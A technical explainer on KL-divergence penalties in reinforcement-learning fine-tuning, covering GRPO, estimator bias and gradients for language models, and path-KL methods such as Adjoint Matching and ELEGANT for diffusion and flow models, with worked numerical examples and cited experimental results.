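A value network for a large language model is often a large network itself. GRPO saves that memory by using the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline. The advantage of the i-th response is

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r) ) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58.

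GRPO also moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. PPO subtracts the term from a response's reward, so it only changes the response's score. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term and differentiates through it.

GRPO keeps the KL term separate from the reward and divides only the reward by the group's standard deviation, so in the original reward units the penalty strength is β times that standard deviation. This is 0.5β when four of eight answers are correct and 0.33β when one is. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and only the penalty affects the update.

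Nearly equal scores cause more trouble. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of four responses that score 0.99999, 1.00001, 0.99999 and 1.00001. GRPO turns these negligible differences into advantages of about ±0.87, while the penalty stays the same size and becomes tiny by comparison. The paper suggests a minimum standard deviation, perhaps 0.1.

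### Three estimates of the divergence

Engineers commonly use three formulas to estimate KL(p || p_ref) from one sample. With ρ = p_ref(x)/p(x), they are

k1 = −log ρ,

k2 = ½ (log ρ)²,

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The first estimator, k1, is the log-ratio. Its average is the KL divergence by definition, although individual values can be negative. The second, k2, is never negative, but its average generally differs from the KL divergence. The third, k3, adds ρ − 1 to k1, which doesn't change the average because ρ averages to 1 over the policy's samples. Since log ρ ≤ ρ − 1, k3 is never negative either.

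Suppose a model has to choose between three words. The policy gives "yes", "no" and "perhaps" probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5.

| Estimate | If the sample is "yes" | If the sample is "no" | If the sample is "perhaps" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 1.386 | −1.386 | 0 | 0.416 | 0.89 |
| k2 | 0.961 | 0.961 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.48 |
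| k3 | 0.636 | 1.614 | 0 | 0.416 | 0.50 |

k3 looks like the best choice because its average matches the true divergence of 0.416 and it is much less noisy than k1. GRPO uses k3, and Liu and colleagues trace that choice to a 2020 note by John Schulman that recommended k3 as an estimator.

The advantage of k3 can disappear when the policy becomes much narrower than the reference. Liu and colleagues showed this by sampling from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 and using a standard normal as the reference. The true divergence was 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples, k1 gave averages between 1.126 and 1.135, but k3 gave averages between 0.66 and 0.98. Here k3 has infinite variance because a few very rare samples have enormous values of ρ. A finite vocabulary rules out infinite variance at a single token, but a milder form of the problem can occur when a policy has nearly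 dropped some of the reference's words.

### Why a good estimate can have the wrong gradient

The policy's parameters affect the KL divergence by determining both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy produces it. Differentiating an estimate on a fixed batch of samples captures only the first effect.

To get the full gradient, differentiate Σ p(x) log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ) with the product rule. This gives Σ ∇p(x) [ log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ) + 1 ]. The 1 drops out because the probabilities always sum to one, which leaves

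∇KL(p || p_ref) = E_p[ log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ) ∇log p(x) ].

Using k1 in the reward gives exactly this, because a policy gradient multiplies each sample's reward by ∇log p(x). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what happens when the code differentiates each estimate as a loss instead:

- The gradient of k1 is ∇log p(x), which averages to zero. The reference doesn't appear in it at all, so the term adds noise and no penalty.
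- The gradient of k2 is log( p(x)/p_ref(x) ) ∇log p(x), which averages to the correct reverse-KL gradient, even though k2 gives the wrong value for the divergence.
- The gradient of k3 is (1 − ρ) ∇log p(x). Its average is −Σ p_ref(x) ∇log p(x), the gradient of the forward KL, KL(p_ref || p).

The table for the three-word example shows the average gradient for each word's logit, the score that the network converts into a probability. Training moves against the gradient, so a word with a positive gradient becomes less likely.

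| Method | "yes" | "no" | "perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 as a loss | 0.388 | −0.180 | −0.208 |
| k1 as a loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 as a loss | 0.300 | −0.300 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.088 | 0.120 | −0.208 |

Suppose the policy produces "yes" too often and "no" too rarely compared with the reference. The correct gradient and k3 used as a loss both move the probabilities of these words back towards the reference. Putting k3 in the reward makes "no" even rarer. Since k3 is never negative, it penalises "no" for differing from the reference, and the policy gradient then lowers the word's probability.

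Tang and Munos point out that k3 pulls the model towards the reference only by accident. Multiplying the added term ρ − 1 by any number λ keeps the estimate's average correct but makes its gradient λ times the forward-KL gradient. At λ = 0 the estimate is just k1, which doesn't pull the model towards the reference.

Liu and colleagues agree about k1 and k2 but describe k3 as a first-order approximation to the correct penalty. The two accounts are compatible because, when ρ is close to 1, 1 − ρ is close to −log ρ, and forward and reverse KL are nearly the same. The approximation is close at ρ = 0.9, where the factors are 0.1 and 0.105, but poor at ρ = 0.25 (the "yes" example), where they are 0.75 and 1.386. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives the forward-KL gradient for k3.

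### How the wrong gradient changes the target

With a forward-KL penalty, the optimal policy is no longer the tilted distribution. Tang and Munos give it as

p(x) = β p_ref(x) / ( λ − r(x) ),

where λ is now a constant chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. In small problems where they could compute the exact answer, training with k3 as a loss moved towards this policy instead of the tilted distribution.

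In the earlier four-output example at β = 1, the tilted distribution produced the overrated output D 35% of the time. The forward-KL optimum produces it 76% of the time, and the mean genuine reward falls from 0.51 to −0.56. As the policy produces an output increasingly more often than the reference does, the log-ratio keeps growing but 1 − ρ never exceeds 1, so a forward-KL penalty resists a rare, overrated output less strongly.

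The forward-KL penalty protects diversity better. At β = 0.25, the tilted distribution almost never produces A, B or C, while the forward-KL optimum still produces them about 6% of the time. Comparing the two penalties at the same β isn't entirely fair, because they use different units. Still, an engineer who expects one penalty and gets the other may choose β badly.

When a word has become very rare, k3 as a loss has the opposite weakness. If the reference gives the word a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.001, 1 − ρ is −399, while the log-ratio is only about −6. The policy seldom samples the word, but a single sample can dominate an update. When stability matters most, Liu and colleagues suggest using p − p_ref as the factor instead, as in MiniMax-01, because it always lies between −1 and 1.

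These derivations treat a response as a single choice, but most code applies the formulas to each token. Tang and Munos show that this gives at best part of the gradient, because choosing a token also affects the divergence at later tokens. PPO includes those later penalties through the total reward from each token on, so even k2 is no longer equivalent to PPO's penalty when the code applies it separately to each token. With k3, the mismatch is worse because the update averages forward-KL gradients over text sampled from the policy, whereas the true forward KL averages over text from the reference. The update is therefore not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

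### Correcting for older samples

All these gradients assume that the samples come from the current policy, which is no longer quite true after the first update on a batch. If a token had probability 0.1 when the policy sampled it and now has probability 0.2, fresh samples would contain it twice as often, so it should count double. Multiplying by the ratio w makes this correction, which is known as importance sampling.

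PPO corrects the penalty automatically, because the log-ratios are part of the reward and w multiplies the whole advantage. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit this correction. They propose replacing the KL loss with its equivalent factor, which is log(p/p_ref) for k2 and 1 − ρ for k3. The code treats this factor as a constant, recalculates it on each pass through the batch, and then applies w and PPO's clipping. It can subtract β times the factor from the advantage before clipping, or clip the reward and penalty separately.

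The combined version is safer because the paper's formula for the separate version takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped penalties. When a token that the policy already overproduces becomes more than 1 + ε times as likely, the penalty's gradient vanishes just when it should lower that token's probability. Taking the larger of the two penalties would avoid this.

The correction is also hard to apply to whole responses, because a response's ratio is the product of hundreds or thousands of token ratios and can be extremely noisy. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) note in *A Comedy of Estimators* that in practice engineers use token ratios instead, which leaves some bias.

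### Does the choice matter in real training runs?

Liu and colleagues tested the three losses with GRPO on maths problems, using versions of Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. For the smaller model, they sampled eight responses to each of 32 prompts and made one update per batch. Every sample therefore came from the current policy, and the runs did not test the importance-sampling correction. Every penalised run used β = 0.5. The table shows average scores on maths tests and on general reasoning tests.

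| Training | 7B, maths | 7B, general | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| No KL term | 41.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| k1 as a loss | 41.8 | 51.5 | 30.9 | 25.3 |
| k2 as a loss | 29.6 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |
| k3 as a loss | 31.4 | 25.5 | 24.1 | 8.3 |

As the theory predicts, using k1 as a loss had much the same effect as using no penalty. In the larger model, the policy drifted further from the reference late in training than with no penalty, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the added noise. The policy stayed closest to the reference with k2, and its rewards varied less than with k3.

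However, both working penalties also prevented much of the improvement. The starting 1.5B model scored 3.5% on ARC-c, a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 25%. Much of the improvement on that test may therefore have come from learning to answer in the expected format, and a strong enough penalty limits even that learning. The experiment confirms which losses restrain the policy, but finding which gives the best results would require testing several values of β and comparing the losses at equal divergence.

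Shah and colleagues did vary β, from 0.05 to 1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with RLOO, and compared k1 and k3 both in the reward and as a loss. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, and this unbiased version gave better results than the biased ones, both on maths and on science questions outside the training task. Training was also stable with k3 as a loss, but it collapsed with k3 in the reward. The collapse is consistent with the three-word example, where "no" was pushed in the wrong direction.

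Using k1 as a loss sometimes made training unstable. This happened for Qwen at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and for Llama at every value tested except 0.1. This irregular pattern suggests that chance played a part, because the added noise grows in proportion to β and should cause instability mainly at large values.

Neither team compared k1 in the reward with k2 as a loss, which are equivalent in theory. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared all three estimates as losses for diffusion language models, applying them to whole responses. Training was stable only with k2. With k1, the estimated divergence became strongly negative and the gradients grew out of control. A true KL divergence is never negative, so an estimate that stays below zero is a warning sign.

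*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by calculating the divergence over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the sampled token. In the three-word example, this gives 0.416 every time. Some noise remains because the policy still samples the preceding text, but the paper proves that the corresponding gradient estimate is unbiased. The method uses more memory because it needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

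### Setting the penalty strength

The simplest approach is to choose β in advance and keep it fixed. The right value depends on the scale of the reward and the length of the responses, since the divergence is a sum over tokens. A total divergence of 6 nats averages 0.2 nats per token in a 30-token summary, but only 0.006 in a 1,000-token answer.

In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues instead chose a target for the divergence and let a controller adjust β. After each batch, the controller calculates the relative error

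e = ( measured KL − target KL ) / target KL,

limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and updates

β ← β (1 + 0.1e).

With a target of 6 nats and a measured divergence of 9, the error is 0.5. The limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. That is the largest increase allowed after any batch, so doubling β takes at least 35 batches. The limit prevents one noisy measurement from disrupting training, but it also makes the controller too slow to stop a sudden collapse.

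A target divergence makes the reward's scale less important. In the four-output example, the optimum at β = 1 has a divergence of 1.19 nats. If someone doubled all the rewards, a controller with that target would settle near β = 2 and the optimal policy would stay the same. Developers still have to choose the target. The controller also lowers β when the divergence is below the target, which pushes the policy further even when the extra reward is small or comes from the estimator's errors.

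### Choosing and replacing the reference

Lambert writes that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts, but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. This choice determines which behaviour the penalty preserves. An instruction-tuned reference keeps the policy close to that model's way of answering, including its faults. If the reference is a raw pretrained model, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from text that merely continues the prompt.

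In a long run, a fixed reference can limit further improvement. One solution is to replace it periodically with a recent copy of the policy, which resets the measured divergence to zero. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, does this and uses k2 as its KL loss. They say the resets overcome the loss of performance caused by the penalty, while the penalty helps prevent overfitting and keeps long runs stable.

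Resetting the reference also weakens the protection. Suppose training reaches the optimum p∗ and then uses p∗ as the new reference. The next optimum is proportional to

p∗(x) exp(r(x)/β), and so to p_ref(x) exp(2r(x)/β).

Running n rounds at β therefore produces the same policy as one round at β/n. In the four-output example, one round at β = 2 gives a mean genuine reward of 0.86, the best in the table. A second round lowers it to 0.51, and after eight rounds the policy almost always produces D. Real training may stop short of the optimum in each round and so drift more slowly, but no fixed β limits the total drift if the resets continue.

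*EMA Policy Gradient* uses an exponential moving average of the policy as the reference, so the reference changes gradually rather than in jumps. The faster the reference follows the policy, the more the penalty resembles PPO's clipping, which limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it moves in total. This matters more when the reward comes from a learned estimator, because each reset gives the policy more room to exploit the estimator's mistakes. A program that checks answers correctly leaves fewer mistakes to exploit.

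## How is the penalty applied to diffusion and flow models?

The KL penalty is easy to compute for a language model because the probability of a text is a product of token probabilities. Diffusion and flow models build an image by gradually changing random noise, and no such product gives the probability of the finished image. Fine-tuning therefore usually penalises changes to the whole generation process. This is simple to compute, but it produces the tilted distribution only if training also accounts for the starting noise.

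### Generation as a random process

A diffusion model starts from pure noise x₀ and turns it into an output x_T over a period of time T. (Some papers run time in the opposite direction.) The process follows a stochastic differential equation,

dxₜ = f(t, xₜ) dt + σ(t) dwₜ.

The drift f is the direction in which the network moves the image at time t, σ(t) is the noise level, and w is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. A computer simulates the process in small steps of length h:

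xₜ₊ₕ = xₜ + h f(t, xₜ) + σ(t) √h ε,

where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. Each step has a Gaussian distribution with a known centre and spread, so its probability density is easy to compute. But many different paths can lead to the same final image, and the image's density is an integral over all of them. With dozens of steps and thousands of numbers in every intermediate state, nobody can compute that integral exactly.

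Flow models usually start from random noise and add none afterwards. The network predicts a velocity, and following it leads from each starting noise to a single image. However, one can add noise at each step and adjust the drift to compensate, which keeps the distribution of states the same at every time. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) uses this to treat flow and diffusion models together. The same adjustment lets engineers choose the noise level σ(t) freely, and their choice matters a great deal for fine-tuning.

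### Penalising the whole path

Fine-tuning adds a drift u to the reference model's drift f. It may also replace the reference's starting distribution ν_ini, usually a standard Gaussian, with a new distribution ν.

Consider one small step from the same state. The reference and the policy both produce a Gaussian with variance σ²h, and their centres are h‖u‖ apart. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance:

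(h‖u‖)² / (2σ²h) = h‖u‖² / (2σ²).

The log-ratio of a whole path is the sum of the log-ratios of its start and its steps, just as the log-ratio of a text is a sum over tokens. Adding everything up and letting h shrink to zero gives the path KL,

KL_path = E[ log( ν(x₀) / ν_ini(x₀) ) + ½ ∫ ‖u(t, xₜ)‖² / σ(t)² dt ],

where the average is over the policy's paths and the integral runs from 0 to T. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, proves this rigorously. (The objective printed by Uehara and colleagues has the ½ in front of both terms, but their proof agrees with the formula here.)

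The formula gives the exact divergence of each step, so engineers don't need the single-sample estimates used for tokens. However, differentiating the step penalties along a fixed path gives an incomplete gradient, because it leaves out how an early step affects the penalties at later ones. Code that penalises each token separately leaves out the same effect.

To see how the path KL relates to the divergence between final outputs, split it according to where each path ends:

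KL_path = KL( p(x_T) || p_ref(x_T) ) + E[ KL( policy's paths to x_T || reference's paths to x_T ) ].

The last term can't be negative, so the path KL is an upper bound on the output KL. A small path KL therefore guarantees that the outputs have changed little. The outputs may also have changed little when the path KL is large, because the policy can reach the same images by different paths.

Uehara and colleagues show that, under the best policy, the paths leading to each output have the same distribution as under the reference, which makes the last term zero. The two penalties are then equal, and the optimum is the tilted distribution, provided that training can also change the starting distribution.

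Tang points out that, unlike KL, other divergences between whole paths generally don't split into a simple penalty for each step. To imitate a different penalty on the outputs, he suggests keeping the path KL and changing the reward.

### The value function and the best drift

The reward scores only finished images, but the policy has to choose a drift for half-finished ones. The value function connects the two:

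vₜ(x) = β log E_ref[ exp( r(x_T)/β ) | xₜ = x ].

One could estimate this value by running the reference from the half-finished image x many times, averaging exp(r/β) over the results and taking β times the logarithm. The value is high when the reference is likely to turn x into an image with a high reward. At time T the image is finished, so v_T equals r. The average inside the logarithm plays the same role as the average over possible endings in the formula for a language model's optimal next token.

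Over a short time h, an added drift u raises the value by about h u · ∇vₜ and costs βh‖u‖²/(2σ²). Setting the derivative of the difference to zero gives the best drift,

u∗(t, x) = σ(t)² ∇vₜ(x) / β.

Using the reward's own gradient, ∇r, is correct only at the very end of sampling. Early on, xₜ is mostly noise, so the update should depend on how a small change to xₜ would affect the final image.

A one-dimensional example shows the error. Suppose the reference starts at 0 and adds noise with σ = 1 and no drift until time 1, so its outputs follow a standard normal distribution. The reward is −(x − 2)²/2, which is highest at x = 2, and β = 1. The tilted distribution is then normal with mean 1 and variance 0.5. The best drift is (2 − x)/(2 − t), but the shortcut uses 2 − x at every time t.

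| Added drift | Mean output | Variance | Mean reward | Output KL | Path KL | Mean reward minus path KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | −2.50 | 0 | 0 | −2.50 |
| 2 − x (shortcut) | 1.26 | 0.43 | −0.49 | 0.93 | 1.01 | −1.49 |
| (2 − x)/(2 − t) (best) | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −1.35 |

The shortcut's push is twice as strong as it should be at the start, because it doesn't account for the noise still to come. It gets a higher reward than the best drift, but the extra KL penalty outweighs the gain, and its outputs are less varied than samples from the tilted distribution. Its path KL is also larger than its output KL, while for the best drift the two are equal.

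A more careful approximation drops the exponential and the logarithm from the value function, leaving the average reward of the samples the reference model would generate from x. Uehara and colleagues show that this is closely related to classifier guidance, which steers a frozen model during sampling. Tang writes that it is unclear how good the approximation is in general. In the example it is no better than the shortcut, because the gradient of the average reward is again 2 − x.

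### Why fixed starting noise biases the result

The example avoided one difficulty by always starting at 0. Real models start from random noise, and it seems natural to leave the distribution of that noise alone and train only the drift. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that the optimum is then

p∗(x₀, x_T) = p_ref(x₀, x_T) exp( ( r(x_T) − v₀(x₀) ) / β ).

The unwanted term v₀(x₀) arises because training can't change how likely each starting noise is, so each one gets its own normalising constant. As a result, images get too little probability if their starting noise tends to lead to high rewards, and too much if it tends to lead to low ones.

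Suppose there are only two starting noises, equally likely, and two pictures, A with reward 0 and B with reward 2. The reference produces B 10% of the time from the first noise and 90% from the second, so it produces each picture half the time overall. At β = 1, the tilted distribution gives B a probability of 88%. If the two noises must stay equally likely, the best policy produces B 45% of the time from the first and 99% from the second, which averages only 72%.

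The bias is worst when the starting noise completely determines the image, as in a flow model without added noise. The first noise then always leads to A and the second to B. Any change to the drift would make the path KL infinite, so fine-tuning with this penalty would have no effect.

Language models don't have this problem because they don't start from random noise. They do have a separate normalising constant for each prompt, but that is intended, since the user chooses the prompt. The starting noise in a diffusion or flow model is sampled at random, so it shouldn't have its own normalising constant.

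### Learning the starting distribution

One way to remove the bias is to let training change the starting distribution. The best choice is ν∗(x₀) ∝ ν_ini(x₀) exp(v₀(x₀)/β), which makes noise with a higher v₀ more common by exactly the amount needed. In the two-picture example, this raises the second noise's probability from 0.5 to 0.80 and B's overall probability to the correct 0.88.

ELEGANT, the control method that Uehara and colleagues compared with unpenalised training on DNA sequences, does this in three stages:

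1. Estimate v₀. Generate outputs with the reference, record each starting noise and the reward of the result, and train a network to predict the reward from the noise.
2. Learn the starting distribution. Train a second, smaller generation problem, in which a diffusion process starts at a fixed point and produces starting noise. Its reward is the estimate of v₀, and it has its own path KL penalty.
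3. Learn the drift. Draw starting noise from the process trained in stage 2, generate outputs, and follow the gradient of the reward minus the path penalty back through the generation steps.

Stage 2 uses a diffusion process because the best starting distribution may have several separate peaks, which a single Gaussian with an adjustable centre can't represent. This process starts from a fixed point, so it has no starting-noise bias itself. However, sampling from the finished model requires running two processes in sequence.

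Stage 1 uses a shortcut: it predicts the plain reward instead of the exact value function, which requires averaging exp(r/β), a numerically unstable calculation when β is small. The shortcut gives the same answer, up to a constant, only if the remaining randomness in the reward is the same for every starting noise. That assumption is false in the two-picture example, where the shortcut would give B a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.88.

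Tang bounds the effect of errors in the learned drift and starting distribution. If η is the largest root-mean-square error of the drift at any time, and ν is the learned starting distribution, the probability of any event under the policy differs from its probability under the tilted distribution by at most

(η/2) √( ∫ 1/σ(t)² dt ) + √( KL(ν || ν∗) / 2 ).

With σ = 1, T = 1, a drift error of 0.1 and a perfect starting distribution, the bound is 0.05. It grows as σ shrinks, because there is less noise to blur the effect of the drift error.

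Uehara and colleagues tested ELEGANT on variants of green fluorescent protein, which are 237 amino acids long. The reward was a network's estimate of how brightly each protein glows, and β was 0.1. Diversity is the average number of single-letter edits needed to turn one generated sequence into another.

| Method | Mean estimated reward | Reported KL | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0 | 2.4 |
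| Guidance | 0.94 | 624 | 2.1 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.96 | 95 | 2.0 |
| ELEGANT | 0.98 | 32 | 2.2 |

ELEGANT achieved the highest reward of the three methods with a third of PPO's divergence and kept the sequences more varied. It also used more information, since it followed the gradient of the reward estimator while PPO used only the estimator's scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from learning the starting distribution.

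The reported divergences are hard to reconcile with the rewards. At β = 0.1, a path KL of 32 subtracts 3.2 from the objective, or 1.6 if the reported KL omits the factor of ½, while the mean reward rose by only 0.08. The reference model would therefore score higher on the objective than the fine-tuned model. The paper normalised the fluorescence scores, so the table may use a different scale from the training runs. If it doesn't, training must have ended far from the optimum.

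### Making the start irrelevant

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias without learning a starting distribution. If the starting noise and the final image are independent, the value v₀ is the same for every starting noise, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In the two-picture example, the reference would then produce B half the time from either noise, and the best policy would produce it 88% of the time from either.

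Independence requires enough noise during generation to erase all trace of the start. For the common type of flow model that moves in a straight line from noise at t = 0 to data at t = 1, the required noise level is

σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t.

This noise schedule is infinite at the start, 18 at t = 0.1, 2 at the halfway point and 0.22 at t = 0.9, and it falls to zero at the end. The early noise removes any dependence on x₀, and the late steps add little enough noise to produce a clean image. In practice, the code shifts the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero. For diffusion models, the schedule matches the original sampler, DDPM, although most people now use samplers that add no noise.

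Engineers need this "memoryless" schedule only during fine-tuning. Afterwards they can generate images with any noise level, including none. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that it is the only schedule that allows this while still producing the tilted distribution. With the schedule in place, the path KL for the straight-line flow becomes

E ∫ ( t/(1 − t) ) ‖v(xₜ, t) − v_ref(xₜ, t)‖² dt,

where v and v_ref are the velocities that the policy and the reference predict. (These have no connection with the value function vₜ.) The penalty is a weighted squared difference between the outputs of two networks.

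Their training algorithm, Adjoint Matching, turns the search for the best drift into regression:

1. Generate images from the current policy with the memoryless schedule.
2. Compute the gradient of the reward at each finished image, and carry it backwards through the reference's generation steps. This gives an estimate of how a small change at each earlier time would have affected the reward.
3. Train the added drift at each step to match σ²/β times that gradient, using squared error.

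A network trained with squared error learns the average of its targets, here taken over the policy's own paths. In the one-dimensional example, the reference has no drift, so the gradient carried backwards is 2 − x₁, where x₁ is the final output. Averaging this gradient over the best policy's continuations from x gives the correct drift, (2 − x)/(2 − t), whereas averaging over the reference's continuations gives 2 − x, which is wrong. Training therefore leaves the best drift unchanged, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that this is true of no other drift.

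The full gradient also includes terms for how a change at time t alters the policy's own later drift. Adjoint Matching omits these terms because they average to zero at the optimum. This saves computation and can reduce noise. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that the result is generally not the true gradient, although it keeps the same optimum. The paper also derives the regression for other noise schedules. If the final sample still depends on the starting noise under these schedules, the starting-noise bias can return.

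Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image flow model on Image Reward, the predictor of human ratings that LaSRO also used. They compared methods at roughly equal training time. DRaFT-1 and DRaFT-40 backpropagate the reward gradient through 1 and 40 generation steps respectively, without a KL penalty. ReFL applies the reward to predictions of the final image made partway through generation. The table shows results for sampling without added noise.

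| Method | Match to the prompt (ClipScore) | Human preference (HPSv2) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At the smaller β, Adjoint Matching had about the same preference score as DRaFT-1 and much more diversity. It clearly beat DRaFT-40 only on how well the images matched the prompt. Every method that greatly improved the preference score also lost much of the original diversity.

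The values of β are tiny, but the path KL they multiply can be very large because it sums contributions from every step and every dimension of the image. Changing β gave a smooth trade-off between reward and diversity. With DRaFT-1, the only comparable control was early stopping, and the result was more sensitive to the stopping point.

### What each kind of method needs

Policy gradient methods such as DDPO and DPOK treat each denoising step as an action, much as language-model training treats each token. They need only the reward's score, but every step must be random. Training also has to store whole denoising paths, and the gradient estimates are noisy because the dozens of steps in each path share one score. When Uehara and colleagues trained an image model for aesthetic scores, PPO with a penalty improved much more slowly than ELEGANT for the same number of reward evaluations.

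Backpropagation methods such as DRaFT and AlignProp differentiate the reward through the generation steps. This makes learning fast, but it requires a differentiable reward or a surrogate like LaSRO's. Backpropagating through every step also takes a lot of memory, which is one reason to use only some of the steps. DRaFT and AlignProp have no KL term in their basic form, and on the DNA task, restricting the updates to some steps did not stop the model from exploiting the estimator. ELEGANT shows that the same kind of gradient works with a penalty.

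Regression methods train the network to match a target. Adjoint Matching needs the gradient of the reward but doesn't have to backpropagate through the policy's whole generation process. PRDP needs only reward scores, but it works with the probabilities of whole denoising paths. It stayed stable on a prompt set where DDPO failed.

Some newer methods don't need the path. They generate finished images with any sampler, add fresh noise to them, and train the network to remove it, with more weight on images that scored above average. This works because the denoising loss, suitably weighted, gives a lower bound on an image's log-probability. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and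 positions. DiffusionNFT reached a score at or near 0.95 in one twenty-fourth of the time taken by Flow-GRPO, a policy gradient method for flow models. Another method, RAM, was 44 to 57 times faster.

These methods are faster, but their penalty is looser. They usually penalise the squared difference between the policy's and the reference's velocities on noised images. This would be the path KL with the right weight at each time, but many implementations use a simpler weight. Passaro and colleagues note that this weakens the connection with the divergence between final outputs.

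### A stronger reference and a variable penalty

Most image generators rely on classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler amplifies the difference between them. Images generated without guidance are often much worse. Many of the faster training methods turn guidance off to save computation, and the penalty then pulls the policy towards an unguided reference that produces poor images.

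*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the guided version of the pretrained model as the reference. Without a reward, this penalty would train the policy to imitate guided sampling in a single prediction. The theory of the tilted distribution is less informative here because, as Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remark, it is generally unclear what distribution a guided model samples from.

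Their method, CRD, also varies the penalty from image to image by multiplying β by the image's reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image with a reward of 0.2 receives a fifth of the full penalty, so the policy can quickly move away from low-scoring images. High-scoring images receive nearly the full penalty, which makes sense because some of them are overrated. But making the penalty depend on the reward changes the optimum, which is no longer the tilted distribution. In tests, the variable penalty sped up training with little loss of image quality.

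The rest of CRD works much like PRDP, except that it estimates the log-ratios from denoising losses instead of whole paths.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the reward. They then measured both image quality and predicted human preference on a separate set of prompts. Some results for other methods come from earlier papers.

| Model | GenEval | Aesthetic score | Image Reward | PickScore |
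|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 21.16 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 5.30 | 0.63 | 22.07 |
| CRD | 0.93 | 5.44 | 0.98 | 22.48 |

The two Flow-GRPO rows give the clearest evidence of the penalty's effect. Adding the penalty left the GenEval score unchanged and prevented most or all of the damage on the other three measures. CRD did better than DiffusionNFT on every measure in the table, but its results against penalised Flow-GRPO are mixed, and part of its advantage is faster training.

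The difference was larger when the reward was for legible text in the picture. DiffusionNFT achieved 97% accuracy and CRD 92%, but on other prompts DiffusionNFT's Image Reward fell to −0.81, while CRD's was 0.87. CRD also failed when a second, moving reference followed the policy too quickly. Its pictures then became plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but showed none of the requested scene.

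### Penalising the outputs as well as the path

The path KL can penalise the policy for taking a different route to the same images, and raising β to protect diversity also slows or limits the improvement in reward. Passaro and colleagues measured this limit with RAM on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At a GenEval score of 0.95, diversity was 0.163 with β = 1, 0.170 with β = 2 and 0.184 with β = 3. The original model's diversity was 0.302, so raising β from 1 to 3 prevented only a small part of the loss. With β = 4, training no longer reached a score of 0.95.

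Their method, DFR, keeps the velocity penalty and adds a term that depends on the distribution of finished images. It does this by adjusting each image's reward according to the other images generated for the same prompt. In the simplest version, the adjustment is

(average distance to the policy's other images) − (average distance to the reference's images).

Suppose two images are both at an average distance of 5 from the reference's images, but one is at an average distance of 2 from the policy's other images and the other at 4. Their adjustments are 2 − 5 = −3 and 4 − 5 = −1. The image that differs more from the policy's other images gets the higher adjustment, which discourages collapse. Subtracting the distance from the reference's images discourages images unlike anything the reference produces. This version corresponds to maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

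The optimum is still a tilted distribution, but with the adjusted reward in place of the original. Since the adjustment depends on the policy's own distribution, the formula no longer gives the optimum directly, and training has to recompute the adjustment as the policy changes. The adjustment is a number added to each image's score, so the method also works with rewards that have no gradient.

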